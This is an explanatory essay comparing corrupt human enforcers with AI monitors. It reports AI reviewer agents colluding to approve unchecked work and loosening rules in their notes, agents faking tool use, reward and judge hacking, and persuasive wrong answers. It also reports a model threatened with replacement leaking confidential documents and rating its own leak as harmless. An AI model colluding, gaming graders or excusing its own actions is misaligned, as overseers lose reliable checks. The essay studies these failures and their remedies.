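The survey included only trucks with their papers in order, about a third of the long-haul trucks on the road. These drivers paid to end a delay rather than to avoid a fine, so the bribes were closer to exploitation than to collusion. Bribes from drivers with something to hide might have responded differently to higher wages.

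Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed what the police expected to earn. They credit the idea to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that higher pay had made policemen "more important" people and that they now needed the income of important people. Pressure from relatives who expected a share of the money could have had a similar effect, though the data cannot show this.

Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The raise may have given officers more to lose, so that the smallest bribes were no longer worth the risk. That would explain why bribes of one cedi, the Ghanaian currency unit, became less common after the raise, while free passage and bribes of two cedis became more common. It would not explain why the police stopped more trucks and argued for longer.

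Other studies of pay and corruption have produced conflicting results. *Money matters* calls the link surprisingly weak. It reports that comparisons between countries find little or no correlation between corruption and public wages, while a few smaller studies find some effect. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang cite a comparison by Van Rijckeghem and Weder as showing less corruption where civil servants earn more, but *Money matters* lists the same comparison among those with weak or no correlations.

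### Bonuses for tax inspectors and fisheries officers

Becker and Stigler's other method, giving enforcers a share of the money, was tested on a large scale in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Khan, Khwaja and Olken, in *Tax Farming Redux* (2016), worked with the provincial government to assign bonuses at random among all 482 of its urban property tax units. Each unit has three officials, led by an inspector who decides how much tax each property owes. Over two years, 218 units received bonuses, averaging 30% of the revenue they collected above a benchmark based on past years. Many of the officials at least doubled their salaries.

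Khan and colleagues expected a bonus to end some corrupt deals and raise the bribe in others, as the harbour example can illustrate. With a 10% chance of discovery, the skipper pays at most 9,000 and the inspector accepts no less than 4,000. If they split the difference, the bribe is 6,500. A 30% share of the fine raises the inspector's minimum to 7,000 and the bribe to 8,000, so the deal survives at a higher price. If the share rises above 50%, the inspector wants more than the skipper will pay, and the deal ends. In Punjab, the tax the owner avoids takes the place of the fine. Owners and inspectors run different risks, so the same bonus should have both effects.

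The results fit this. Revenue grew 46% faster in units with bonuses than in the rest, and 64% faster in units where the bonus depended on revenue alone. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that inspectors newly assessed or reassessed, on average at about the correct value. The owners of these properties paid much more tax and did not report higher bribes. Most other owners paid the same tax as before, but said the going rate for a bribe on a property like theirs was about 594 rupees (roughly 32%) higher.

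The tax figures come from official records, checked against the tax department's bank records. The bribe figures come from a survey of more than 16,000 taxpayers, who reported the going rate for bribes, not necessarily what they had paid themselves. They also said that bribes had become more frequent. Inspectors seem to have concentrated on valuable properties, since the taxable value of those they reassessed was about 67% higher than that of the typical property. A government that wants revenue could be satisfied with this, because the scheme based on revenue alone returned 35 to 51% on the money spent, but owners who still had a deal with their inspector mostly just paid a larger bribe.

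The bonus's effect also depended on how officials earned it. A second version, which adjusted the bonus for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments, raised current revenue by about half as much as the version based on revenue alone. In a third, a committee of senior tax officials ranked the units on a wider set of criteria, some of them subjective, and any gain in revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. Khan and colleagues do not attribute this result to corruption on the committee.

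In the South African fisheries department, managers had more say over bonuses, and according to *Corruption in Governance of the Commons*, corrupt senior managers used performance pay to reward subordinates who colluded with them. An inspector who earns a bonus for colluding can accept a smaller bribe than before, and one who refuses loses both the bribe and the bonus. Sundström concludes that performance pay is a poor way to reduce bribery in enforcement agencies where corruption is already common.

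The evidence from Punjab does not contradict him. Bonuses there depended on tax revenue paid into a bank, which a manager could not easily fake. Compliance in a harbour is harder to measure, because few recorded violations can mean either that skippers are honest or that inspectors are bribed, and somebody has to decide which. If that person takes bribes too, higher rewards for good performance can pay for more corruption.

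### How corruption spreads or dies out

The bribe condition describes one inspector and one skipper, but inspectors and skippers also learn from what others get away with. *Games of Corruption*, by Lee, Sigmund and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of illegal logging in which people copy whoever is doing better.

Loggers in the model meet in pairs and can agree to hire an enforcer, each paying a fee. Some agree, and log legally if their partner also agrees. Others agree but log illegally, hoping to bribe the enforcer. A third group refuses and logs illegally. An honest enforcer penalises illegal logging, while a corrupt one takes a bribe smaller than the penalty.

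Logging legally is cheaper than logging illegally when enough enforcers are honest. If the penalty is A, the bribe is B and logging legally costs c, the share of honest enforcers must be above (c − B)/(A − B). For example, with a penalty of 10, a bribe of 2 and a legal logging cost of 4, more than a quarter of enforcers must be honest. Smaller bribes raise the share needed.

Lee and colleagues started the model from 100 random mixtures of loggers and enforcers. In 72 runs, everyone ended up logging legally, with a fairly high share of honest enforcers. In the other 28, everyone logged illegally and nobody hired an enforcer. The same rules, penalties and bribes could lead to either result, depending on the starting mixture.

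Corrupt enforcers earn more than honest ones as long as anyone pays bribes, but they never take over completely. If all the loggers obey the rule, nobody pays bribes, and if nobody hires enforcers, neither type earns anything. In both cases, honest enforcers do no worse than corrupt ones and can survive.

At that point, small influences can decide the outcome. In another version, a few enforcers occasionally changed their behaviour regardless of pay. When honest and corrupt enforcers switched at the same rate, the population always ended up with almost all loggers obeying the rule, even if corruption was widespread at the start. When honest enforcers turned corrupt six times as often as corrupt ones turned honest, it always ended up with most loggers breaking the rule. Lee and colleagues infer that training enforcers, or giving them a modest incentive to be honest, could have a large effect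 relative to the effort involved.

Information about enforcers also helped. When loggers always recognised honest enforcers and sometimes recognised corrupt ones, 95 of the 100 starting points led to legal logging, because loggers who wanted the rule followed could avoid enforcers they knew were corrupt.

South African fishermen have no such choice, because the state appoints the inspectors and fishermen cannot dismiss bad ones. The model also assumes that enforcers lose nothing by reporting offenders and that offenders seldom retaliate, but the honest officials Sundström describes received threats. In the model, the same rules can sustain either honesty or corruption, which fits his account of colleagues following each other's example. The figures of 72 and 95 come from the payoffs chosen for the model and are not estimates for any real forest. Companies that choose their own AI monitors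 are closer to the model's loggers, because they can replace a monitor they distrust or do without one.

### A weak AI monitor over a stronger system

Paying a monitor well works only if the monitor wants money. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties do what the designer wants, and it can work with other preferences too. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI systems. The paper treats a system's preferences either as whatever its training has reinforced or as shorthand for consistent behaviour.

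In one of their examples, a weak AI monitor regulates a stronger system. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The strong system can see the right number but aims too high by a bias, b. The monitor cannot see the right number, but it knows b, perhaps from reading the system's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w, so its preferred result is too high by w. The human wants the right number, and the human's loss is the square of any error.

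In the simplest case, the monitor either approves the system's choice or rejects it, and rejection fixes the action at one half. Suppose the system's bias, b, is 0.3 and the monitor's bias, w, is 0.1. The human's loss is 0.09 under approval and about 0.083 on average under rejection, so the human would prefer rejection. But the monitor partly shares the system's bias towards results that are too high, so its own loss is 0.04 under approval and about 0.093 on average under rejection. It therefore approves the system's choice without a bribe.

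Giving the monitor more power can help. If the monitor can limit which actions the strong system may take, the human's loss falls to about 0.063. If it can also set the system's rewards, the loss falls to 0.01, because the monitor corrects everything except its own bias. But if the strong system had no bias, the same power would let the monitor introduce an error of 0.1, when approval alone would have caused no loss. With these numbers, the human does best with approval alone if the strong system is biased less than about 9% of the time, and with reward-setting if it is biased more than about 12% of the time. In between, limiting the strong system's actions works best.

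Bergemann and colleagues then construct a set of reward schedules that removes the monitor's influence. Each schedule corrects for a particular bias in the strong system, and the monitor must choose one. If the monitor picks the schedule that matches the true bias, the system chooses the right number. If it picks another for its own benefit, the system sometimes takes an extreme action that harms the monitor far more than the gain helps it. For example, understating the bias by 0.1 triggers the extreme action in one case out of ten. The human only needs to know the largest bias the monitor could have.

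This gives the monitor something to lose without paying it a salary. The extreme outcome corresponds to L, and the share of cases in which it occurs corresponds to q. But the human has to be willing to threaten an outcome that is also bad for the human, and the monitor has to care about that outcome. The threat has no effect if the monitor repeats habits from training instead of responding to the choice in front of it.

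How well the bribe condition carries over to other AI monitors depends on what L stands for. If a company runs the monitor and earns money from what it lets through, L can be a fine, damages or lost customers, and the condition applies almost unchanged. For a model in training, L can be lost reward. After training, the threat of replacement can matter only to a model with a goal that replacement would frustrate, and the evidence for such goals comes from tests. The case for a pension is even weaker, because a pension assumes someone who values future income.

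Tirole's extra pay for evidence carries over more easily to AI monitors, since a developer can reward an AI reviewer for having the evidence, as Luo and colleagues did. Secret incentives look less promising because an agent that can submit many variants of an action to the same monitor may learn what gets through, much as a skipper learns which inspectors take small bribes. An agent built on the same model as the monitor might predict its decision without submitting anything.

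Bergemann and colleagues also assume that rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit, which a fisheries department could never assume about salaries. In the bribe condition, an unlimited L would bring the threshold close to zero, so very rare checks would be enough. This would hold only if the model's behaviour changed in proportion to such large penalties, as the theory assumes.

The example also never lets the strong system offer the monitor anything. The agents in the ten-round reviewing game came to approve each other's work without any offer. A reward schedule that keeps a monitor honest in a single decision could fail when the two systems meet again and can return favours.

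## AI reviewers that are rewarded for approving

The two agents in the ten-round reviewing game began approving each other's work because of how the game awards points. Luo and colleagues calculated how many points each verdict earns, traced how the agents' decisions changed, and then trained a model to follow the rule.

### The rules of the game

The two players are copies of the same language model. They use software tools to solve tasks such as analysing code or searching data, which typically leaves a log of 3,000 to 17,000 characters. Each agent can send the other only five messages of up to 200 characters, so it can never send the complete, unaltered log that the rule requires. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to reject every time.

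After each round, an agent earns 10 points if its own verdict was right, and another 10 if the other agent's verdict on its work was right. It then reads the result and writes a private note that it can consult in later rounds.

The feedback is accurate, but it doesn't reward refusing to guess. Agents are instructed to maximise their reward while complying with the rule. Read literally, this instruction puts the rule first, so an agent that accepts without the log violates its instructions no matter how many points it earns.

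### Why approval earns more

Suppose the log has not arrived and the other agent's work is correct with probability p. On average, accepting earns 10p points and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more points whenever p is above one half. The agents get about 87% of their tasks right, so accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. The 10 points for the other agent's verdict do not affect this comparison, because they do not depend on what the first agent decides in that round.

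A developer might try to fix this with a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues use a scale on which a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. If the work is sound with probability p, accepting earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, while rejecting earns (1 − p) − p. Rejecting earns more only if λ is greater than (4p − 2)/(1 − p). With p at 0.87, that is 1.48/0.13, or about 11. On the game's own scale, the penalty would have to be about 57 points, while a verdict earns at most 10.

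| How often the other agent is right | Average points for accepting | Average points for rejecting | Penalty λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

The penalty has to grow because it applies only when the work is faulty, and better agents produce faulty work less often. The pay needed to keep an inspector honest rises for a similar reason when head office discovers fewer bribes. But a fisheries department can raise the chance of discovery by checking more often, whereas the chance that an AI reviewer is penalized depends on how good the agents are at their tasks. If a developer found the right penalty and later switched to a better model, approving without checking could again bring the reviewer more reward than checking, without the developer noticing. A very large penalty also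 makes training harder, because a few rare mistakes then dominate what the model learns.

The principal uses a reviewer to find the 13% of work that is wrong. A reviewer that accepts everything finds none of it, and the principal could have assumed that the work was right, as it is 87% of the time, without a reviewer.

### From a rejection to an approval

Luo and colleagues ran ten games with Qwen3.6-27B, an openly downloadable model. In the first round, no agent accepted work without the log, so the model was evidently able to apply the rule.

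When an agent rejected without the log, the feedback contradicted it 91% of the time. After such feedback, the agent wrote a note that loosened the rule in 78% of cases. In one note, an agent decided that, "given the technical constraints", it needed only "sufficient evidence". After loosening the rule in a note, an agent accepted without the log in the next round 72% of the time, compared with 9% when the note left the rule unchanged. After an agent accepted without the log and earned the points, it accepted without the log again in the next round 98% of the time.

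The pressure built up as the game went on, and the chance that an agent would give in rose from 30% after one contradicted rejection to 83% after three. Every agent had accepted without the log at least once by the sixth round. Both agents accepted without it in 65% of all rounds, and in 97.5% of rounds seven to ten.

Luo and colleagues identified the loosened notes by searching for keywords, so the figures for notes are approximate. A loosened note also may not have caused the acceptance that followed it, since the same feedback could have produced both. Still, agents that received the same kind of feedback but did not loosen the rule rarely gave in, which suggests the notes matter.

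The points favour approval for any model that gets most tasks right, but some models resist much better than others. Luo and colleagues also scored transcripts that the game's designers had published for ten models. On the same sequences of tasks, both agents accepted without the log in 85% of rounds with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 14% with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model. Gemma was slightly better at the tasks, so it had slightly more points to gain from approving. The calculation shows which choice the points favour, but it cannot predict how strongly a given model will respond to them.

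### Whether the agents care about points

The game does not change the model itself. The points are only text that the agent reads, so it is not obvious that earning them is a gain.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical score after each answer, then showed them all their earlier answers with the scores. The answers improved as this record grew. The researchers concluded that a model can pursue a higher score while it is in use, without further training.

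Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, saw a similar improvement, then reversed the scores so that the best attempts had the worst scores. The models still did much better than they did without earlier attempts to read. In another test, they gave six models the same earlier attempts with true, reversed or random scores. True scores led to the best results in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and programming problem. Reading earlier attempts also made one model more than twice as likely to repeat one of them, and the attempts it repeated were not only the good ones.

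These tests left out the written reflections in which agents in the reviewing game reinterpret the rule. The agents in that game also read a sentence about which verdict was wrong, which may influence them more than a number alone. But an agent that accepts again in 98% of cases after a rewarded acceptance may be copying its last verdict as much as seeking the next 10 points.

The agents gain in the sense that the game gives them more points, and many cite this feedback when they justify a verdict. This doesn't show that they want points the way a human inspector might want a material reward. A model that repeats what earlier feedback marked as right, and treats its own notes as true, can collude without intending to deceive anyone.

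### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues' remedy, PROVE, changes the reward used to train the model but leaves the game's points and feedback alone. If the complete log has arrived, the reward is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If it has not arrived, the reward is 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for accepting it, even if the work turns out to be correct.

Without the log, rejecting now always earns the reviewer one more than approving, however often the other agent is right, so the developer doesn't have to readjust a penalty as the agents improve. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection without evidence, so rejecting everything without looking is not the best strategy either.

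A simple program decides whether the log arrived. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the messages. No language model makes this decision, so the agents cannot change it by persuasion.

The same model does the tasks and reviews them, so training it as a reviewer could make it worse at the tasks. Luo and colleagues therefore reward each step according to the result it affects. A private note gets the reward of the verdict that follows it, and work on a task gets a reward if the answer is correct. After four rounds of training, the model solved 86.7% of the tasks when training included the task reward and 80.8% when it didn't.

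After 192 training games of six rounds each, Luo and colleagues tested the model on ten new sequences of ten rounds. Both agents accepted without the log in 1% of rounds, down from 65%. Acceptances without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5% of the agents' individual verdicts. The share of tasks solved went from 87.0% to 86.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, although the test could have missed a fall of up to five percentage points.

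The trained agents were under more pressure than the untrained ones. They kept rejecting, so the feedback contradicted them 164 times, compared with 50 times before training. They still wrote notes that loosened the rule after about a third of these contradictions, but they acted on such a note in the next round only 9% of the time.

The one remaining round of collusion came closer to a deal than the usual pattern did. After seven rejections, an agent wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". In the next round, the other agent signalled that it would accept, and the first agent cited their "mutual agreement" in its verdict. Both went back to rejecting in the round after that.

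Luo and colleagues also tested a version of the game in which the agents could send the complete log. After receiving the log, the trained model accepted in 92.3% of cases, almost the same as before training, so it had not merely learned to reject.

Following the rule did not make the model much better at finding mistakes, though. Luo and colleagues report that the trained model rejected 70% of faulty work, up from 25%, but this figure combines both versions of the game, and in one of them the rule requires the model to reject everything. In the version where agents could send the log, their figures imply that the model accepted faulty work in 15 of 200 verdicts, down from 18. The training therefore helps a principal who wants reviewers to demand evidence much more than one who wants them to spot errors in it.

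The training worked even when only one agent in a pair had received it. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained agent behaved as before. This matters because, according to a study that Luo and colleagues cite, a colluding agent continues to accept unchecked work after its partner is replaced.

All of these results come from one environment. The model still followed the rule when Luo and colleagues reworded it, and when they halved or doubled the message limit, but the tasks and the kind of evidence stayed the same. The method works only if a program can recognise the evidence the rule depends on, such as a complete log or a set of passed tests. It doesn't help when a reviewer has to use judgement to assess the evidence, for example to decide whether an argument is sound.

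The agents must also be unable to forge the evidence. Luo and colleagues note that agents faked tool use in their own transcripts during the break-in at Hugging Face. A reviewer rewarded for receiving a log will get the same reward for a forged log as for a real one, unless something outside the agents' control, such as a signed record, exposes the forgery.

### The right grade for the wrong reason

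Rewarding only the outcome can also teach a reviewer to invent faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs by listing the problems it found and giving each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the grader's reward depended mainly on how close its score was to the human experts' score. If an expert had given a flawed proof 0.5, the grader could name a flaw that did not exist, give 0.5, and receive the full reward.

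Shao and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether the problems the grader reported were real and justified the score, and made the grader's reward depend partly on the result of this check. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before, so the scores alone would not have shown the improvement.

The 0.96 figure is uncertain because it comes from the second model, and the grader was trained to score well with that same model. Some of the improvement could come from the grader learning what the second model scores highly. The second model learned from examples rated by human experts, so its scores partly reflect their judgment, but new expert ratings would be better evidence.

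### When a model grades its own answers

Developers can save money by letting a model grade its own answers during training. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, training can raise the model's reward by improving its answers or by making its grading more lenient.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts that contain several requirements, such as a length limit and a word to avoid. The model wrote an answer, then voted yes or no on each requirement in a checklist. Its reward depended on the yes votes. Over 400 training steps, the reward it gave itself rose, but its score on a separate, program-graded test of following instructions fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

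Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse and give two reasons for it. First, the model tends to overrate the kind of answer it writes most easily, because the same training shaped both its writing and its judgement. Second, an update that makes the model vote yes more often raises the reward just as surely as one that improves its answers, so ordinary training does not favor better answers.

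Of the AI systems discussed here, a grader rewarded for approving is the closest to an inspector paid a commission for every boat he clears. Each approval produces a reward, which makes the grader more likely to approve again. The gain is only this change in behaviour, and it does not require the model to notice the connection, let alone plan to exploit it.

To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on grading examples with known answers, and on its own answers where its repeated votes clearly agreed. They penalized yes votes on items where the votes were split and the answer as a whole had failed. With all these measures, the test score reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain over the starting point. With a separate, much larger model as the grader, it reached 85.0% after 500 steps. In a simpler version of the set-up, a heavier penalty gave a slightly worse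 result, probably because it discouraged deserved approvals as well as undeserved ones.

At each training step, *LaSeR* (2025) counts the correct and incorrect answers and reweights the grading examples so that the more common kind does not dominate. The correction therefore adjusts to how often the work is correct. A fixed penalty fails in the reviewing game because its right size depends on that rate. But the reweighting needs a rule-based checker to determine which answers are correct.

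### Answers that persuade the judge

A model can also win more approval without its judge becoming more lenient. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had models solve school mathematics problems and judge their own answers. For each problem, the training favoured an answer the judge had accepted over one it had rejected. Neither the model nor the judge saw the correct answers, which Zhou used only to measure the results.

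The main experiment used a small Qwen3 model and ran the training three times from different random starting points. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In one of the three runs, the judge approved 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

To find out what had changed, Zhou had the original judge review answers from before and after the training, on a smaller set of problems. Its false approvals also rose, from 65% to 89%, because the answers had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, approval of wrong answers did not rise in this way, and accuracy rose slightly.

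The persuasive errors also worked on judges that were not used in the training. A judge from the Llama family approved 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and one from the Gemma family approved 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel of three judges from different families, which had to be unanimous, approved 55% in the same run. These other judges gained nothing from approving and had no arrangement with the model that wrote the answers.

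The effect was less consistent in other model families. Zhou repeated the full procedure five times with a Gemma model. In three runs, approval rose without any improvement in accuracy, and false approvals went from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no such rise, so a single clean run would not show that a set-up is safe. A more limited test with Llama found a weaker effect, perhaps because the Llama judge was stricter to begin with, approving only 13% of its own model's wrong answers.

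Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. A judge that approves everything can overstate accuracy only by the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason at length, it got 84% of the problems right before training, and after training the judge's approval rate was about nine percentage points above the true accuracy. Improving the workers therefore leaves fewer wrong answers to approve in Zhou's experiment, whereas in the reviewing game it strengthens the incentive to approve without checking.

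Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when unsure helped little, and it still approved 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the given one cut this to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the given answer in both cases. Zhou concludes that the judge could solve most of the problems but had been influenced by the answer it was shown.

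Zhou then based the training reward on a stricter version of this method, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the other answer. Across three runs, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the method prevented false approvals without making the model better at mathematics. In three runs with the Gemma model and a Qwen3 judge, false approvals stayed at about 0.5%.

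Like Luo and colleagues' log, the judge's own answer is evidence the judge must have before it can approve. But this evidence is only as reliable as the judge. In a programming test, the smallest judge overstated the quality of the work even more when it had to write its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out most essays and advice.

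### Whether to update the judge

A judge that shares its weights with the model it grades can learn to say yes, so a developer might use a separate judge and keep it fixed. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested twelve pairings of a small model with a fixed judge on school mathematics. Approval rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the twelve.

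How badly this turned out depended on the judge. With one of the weakest, a model's approval rate rose from 62% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With the strongest judge in the main tests, the same model's approval rate rose from 47% to 58% and its accuracy stayed at 33%. Even that judge approved a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by about five percentage points, so the judge does seem to have limited that model's progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward, possibly for reasons unrelated to the judge. When a judge is fixed, its errors earn reward for the model it grades but not for the judge.

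In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a separate judge but kept training it alongside the model. With a fixed judge, the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum after about 120 steps, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell sharply. They report that average accuracy across five tests fell from 54.9% to 38.9%, although the five results they list for the fixed judge average only about 29%. When they updated the judge throughout training, the reward stayed at a realistic level and average accuracy rose to 58.0%.

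This only appears to contradict Dash and colleagues, whose model collapsed when the judging changed along with the answers. The judge in *Cooper* has its own weights, sees the correct answer to each problem, and learns from examples checked by a rule-based program. In an earlier test, 345 of the 360 answers that this program marked as correct were correct. For each answer the program marks as correct, another model writes a version with a wrong result, and the judge learns to score the correct one higher. This training rewards the judge for telling right answers from wrong ones, not for approving.

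*Cooper* therefore does not show that updating a judge is enough to keep it reliable. When Hong and colleagues used only the rule-based program as the reward, without the judge, average accuracy reached 57.5%, almost as high as with the updated judge. Most of the protection could have come from the program and the answer key. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model and its judge can adapt to each other and converge on a new, less visible way of gaming the reward. A developer who updates both needs a source of correct answers that neither can influence.

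## Leniency without a bribe

An AI reviewer in training may be lenient because approval earns it a reward. Other monitors let violations pass without gaining anything. Among human officers, one common reason is that the people they police are also their neighbours.

### Officers who live among the people they police

Fishing rules set by a distant government often have little support among the people who have to follow them. In an earlier study by the economist Wisdom Akpalu, only 11% of 310 skippers in an overfished community agreed that the official rule on the mesh size of nets was "a right thing". If an officer enforces such a rule in his own village, his neighbors may shun him.

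Akpalu, Eggert and Vondolia (2009), in *Enforcement of Exogenous Environmental Regulations, Social Disapproval, and Bribery*, built an economic model of this officer. He has a fixed amount of time, L, and spends part of it, E, on enforcement and the rest on leisure. Enforcement earns a wage, which buys goods, c, but it also brings disapproval, which grows with effort. The officer chooses the effort that makes

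α ln c + β ln(L − E) − θ ln E

as large as possible. The weights α, β and θ show how much he cares about goods, leisure and disapproval. The solution is E = L(α − θ)/(α + β − θ).

Suppose L is 100 hours, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. If nobody disapproves, θ is 0 and the officer spends 60 hours on enforcement. Enforcement falls to 50 hours when θ is 0.1, and to about 33 when θ is 0.2. As θ approaches 0.3, it drops to zero, although nobody has offered a bribe.

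The wage does not appear in the solution, so a raise would change nothing. Akpalu and colleagues present this as a result about officers who face disapproval, but the wage also drops out when θ is zero. This happens because, with the logarithms, a higher wage makes each hour of work more rewarding but the officer's need for money less pressing, and the two effects cancel exactly. The result is therefore weak evidence that pay makes no difference to real officers.

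A bribe gives the officer income that requires no enforcement, so he can afford to enforce less, which also gives his neighbours less to resent. But he feels some shame about taking it, and he loses his job if anyone discovers the bribe, which is more likely when it is large. As the bribe grows, his enforcement effort falls. Once the bribe exceeds a certain size, the equations no longer give a definite level of effort, which Akpalu and colleagues interpret as the collapse of enforcement. A higher wage raises the bribe needed to reach that point, so pay does matter in the model once bribes are available.

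In the South African harbours, officers could be lenient in return for friendship. In this model, the officer's ties to his neighbours make strict enforcement harder for him even before anyone offers him anything.

Akpalu and colleagues had data for only part of the argument. In a 2003 survey, 459 skippers on 21 beaches along the Tanzanian shore of Lake Victoria answered questions about illegal nets. Violations were more common on beaches where a larger share of violators had bribed an officer. The link was significant only at the 10% level, and frequent violations could also have led to frequent bribes. The analysis included no measure of disapproval.

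Better evidence of the effect of disapproval comes from Zanzibar, where the government stations officials called Bwana Dikos in villages and at landing sites. They are the village enforcers who, in the Tanzanian research that Sundström cites, did not report their neighbours' illegal catches. The researcher de la Torre-Castro called their difficulty the "loyalty dilemma", although poverty explained the most about how they worked, and kinship also interfered. These causes probably reinforce each other, since a poor officer may depend on the same neighbours he would have to report.

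Villagers in Zanzibar now do some of this work themselves. Mongabay's *Women patrol Tanzania's Pemba waters in a community-led push* (2026) describes committees on the island of Pemba that draw up fishing rules and enforce them. Akpalu and colleagues cite research in which people follow rules more readily when their own community made them, so a village patrol may meet less resentment than an official with orders from the capital, although the people it stops are still neighbours.

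### When a model reviews its own action

A language model has no social ties to protect, but it can still show the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found, rating an action more leniently when the action appears to be its own. In the study's baseline, a user presents an action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the other versions, the action appears in the model's own output, either in the same response as the rating or in an earlier turn.

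The tasks involved code and computer use. In one coding task, the models wrote patches to fix reported faults in programs, then rated whether the patches were correct. The faults came from SWE-bench, a benchmark with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose faults that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that mistakes would be likely.

For another coding task, the researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as maintainers' notes, that encouraged unsafe practices. They kept only the patches that followed this advice, then asked the models to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. The computer-use tasks included 200 prepared situations, half of them scam or phishing emails, and a simulated office where a model threatened with replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

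Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the correctness ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

In one test, the AUROC was 0.99 when the monitor rated its own patches in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and to 0.89 when the patch and the rating were in the same response. At 0.89, the monitor misordered about 11 in 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, compared with about one in 100 at 0.99. The drop came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches. In the approval task, which used planted comments, the bias made a monitor five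 times more likely to approve insecure code.

In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. A model's average ratings of the same insecure patches typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, named another model or gave no author. A prompt that names the author leaves the patch in the user's message, where the model treats it like any other submission. When the patch is in the model's own turn, the model has already offered it as its answer. Khullar and colleagues think this works like a commitment that biases the later judgement,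 but they did not trace the cause inside the models.

The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself. It often vanished when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the same position, which suggests that the models recognise their own work in some way.

This makes the problem easy to miss, because developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. When the monitor rated another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that presented the patch as the monitor's own. A developer who ran only this test would expect about one error in 100 pairs but get 8 or 11 once the monitor began reviewing its own work. The developer might also set the approval cut-off in the wrong place.

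More reasoning before the rating did not consistently reduce the bias. On essays written in advance, seven of the ten models were on average harsher when the essay was presented as their own, so the bias was far from universal. The tasks were short and the models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in today's long working sessions is unknown.

### A preference for familiar text

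Self-preference is a separate bias, in which a model favours its own outputs over the alternatives. It can be hard to tell from good judgement, because the texts differ and the model's own may really be better. A test for self-attribution bias avoids this difficulty by keeping the text the same and changing only how it is presented.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examines a wider form of self-preference, in which judges favour text from other models in their own family. Judges from four families of downloadable models compared answers to 194 prompts, two at a time and in both orders. No judge rated its own text. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which may hide some real favouritism.

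They also found that comparing a judge's scores for its own family's answers with its scores for other families' answers can misstate its bias, because the answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the available points and other families' answers 46% on average, a gap of 16 points. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group, and judges from the other families gave them 54.4%. The 7.6-point difference between the judges' scores for Qwen's answers is a better measure of bias because every judge is rating the same answers. Yi's answers were the weakest, so the first comparison hid a bias of the same size in the Yi judge.

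| Family that wrote the answers | Points from its own family's judge | Points from the other judges | Bias | Apparent bias by the misleading method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

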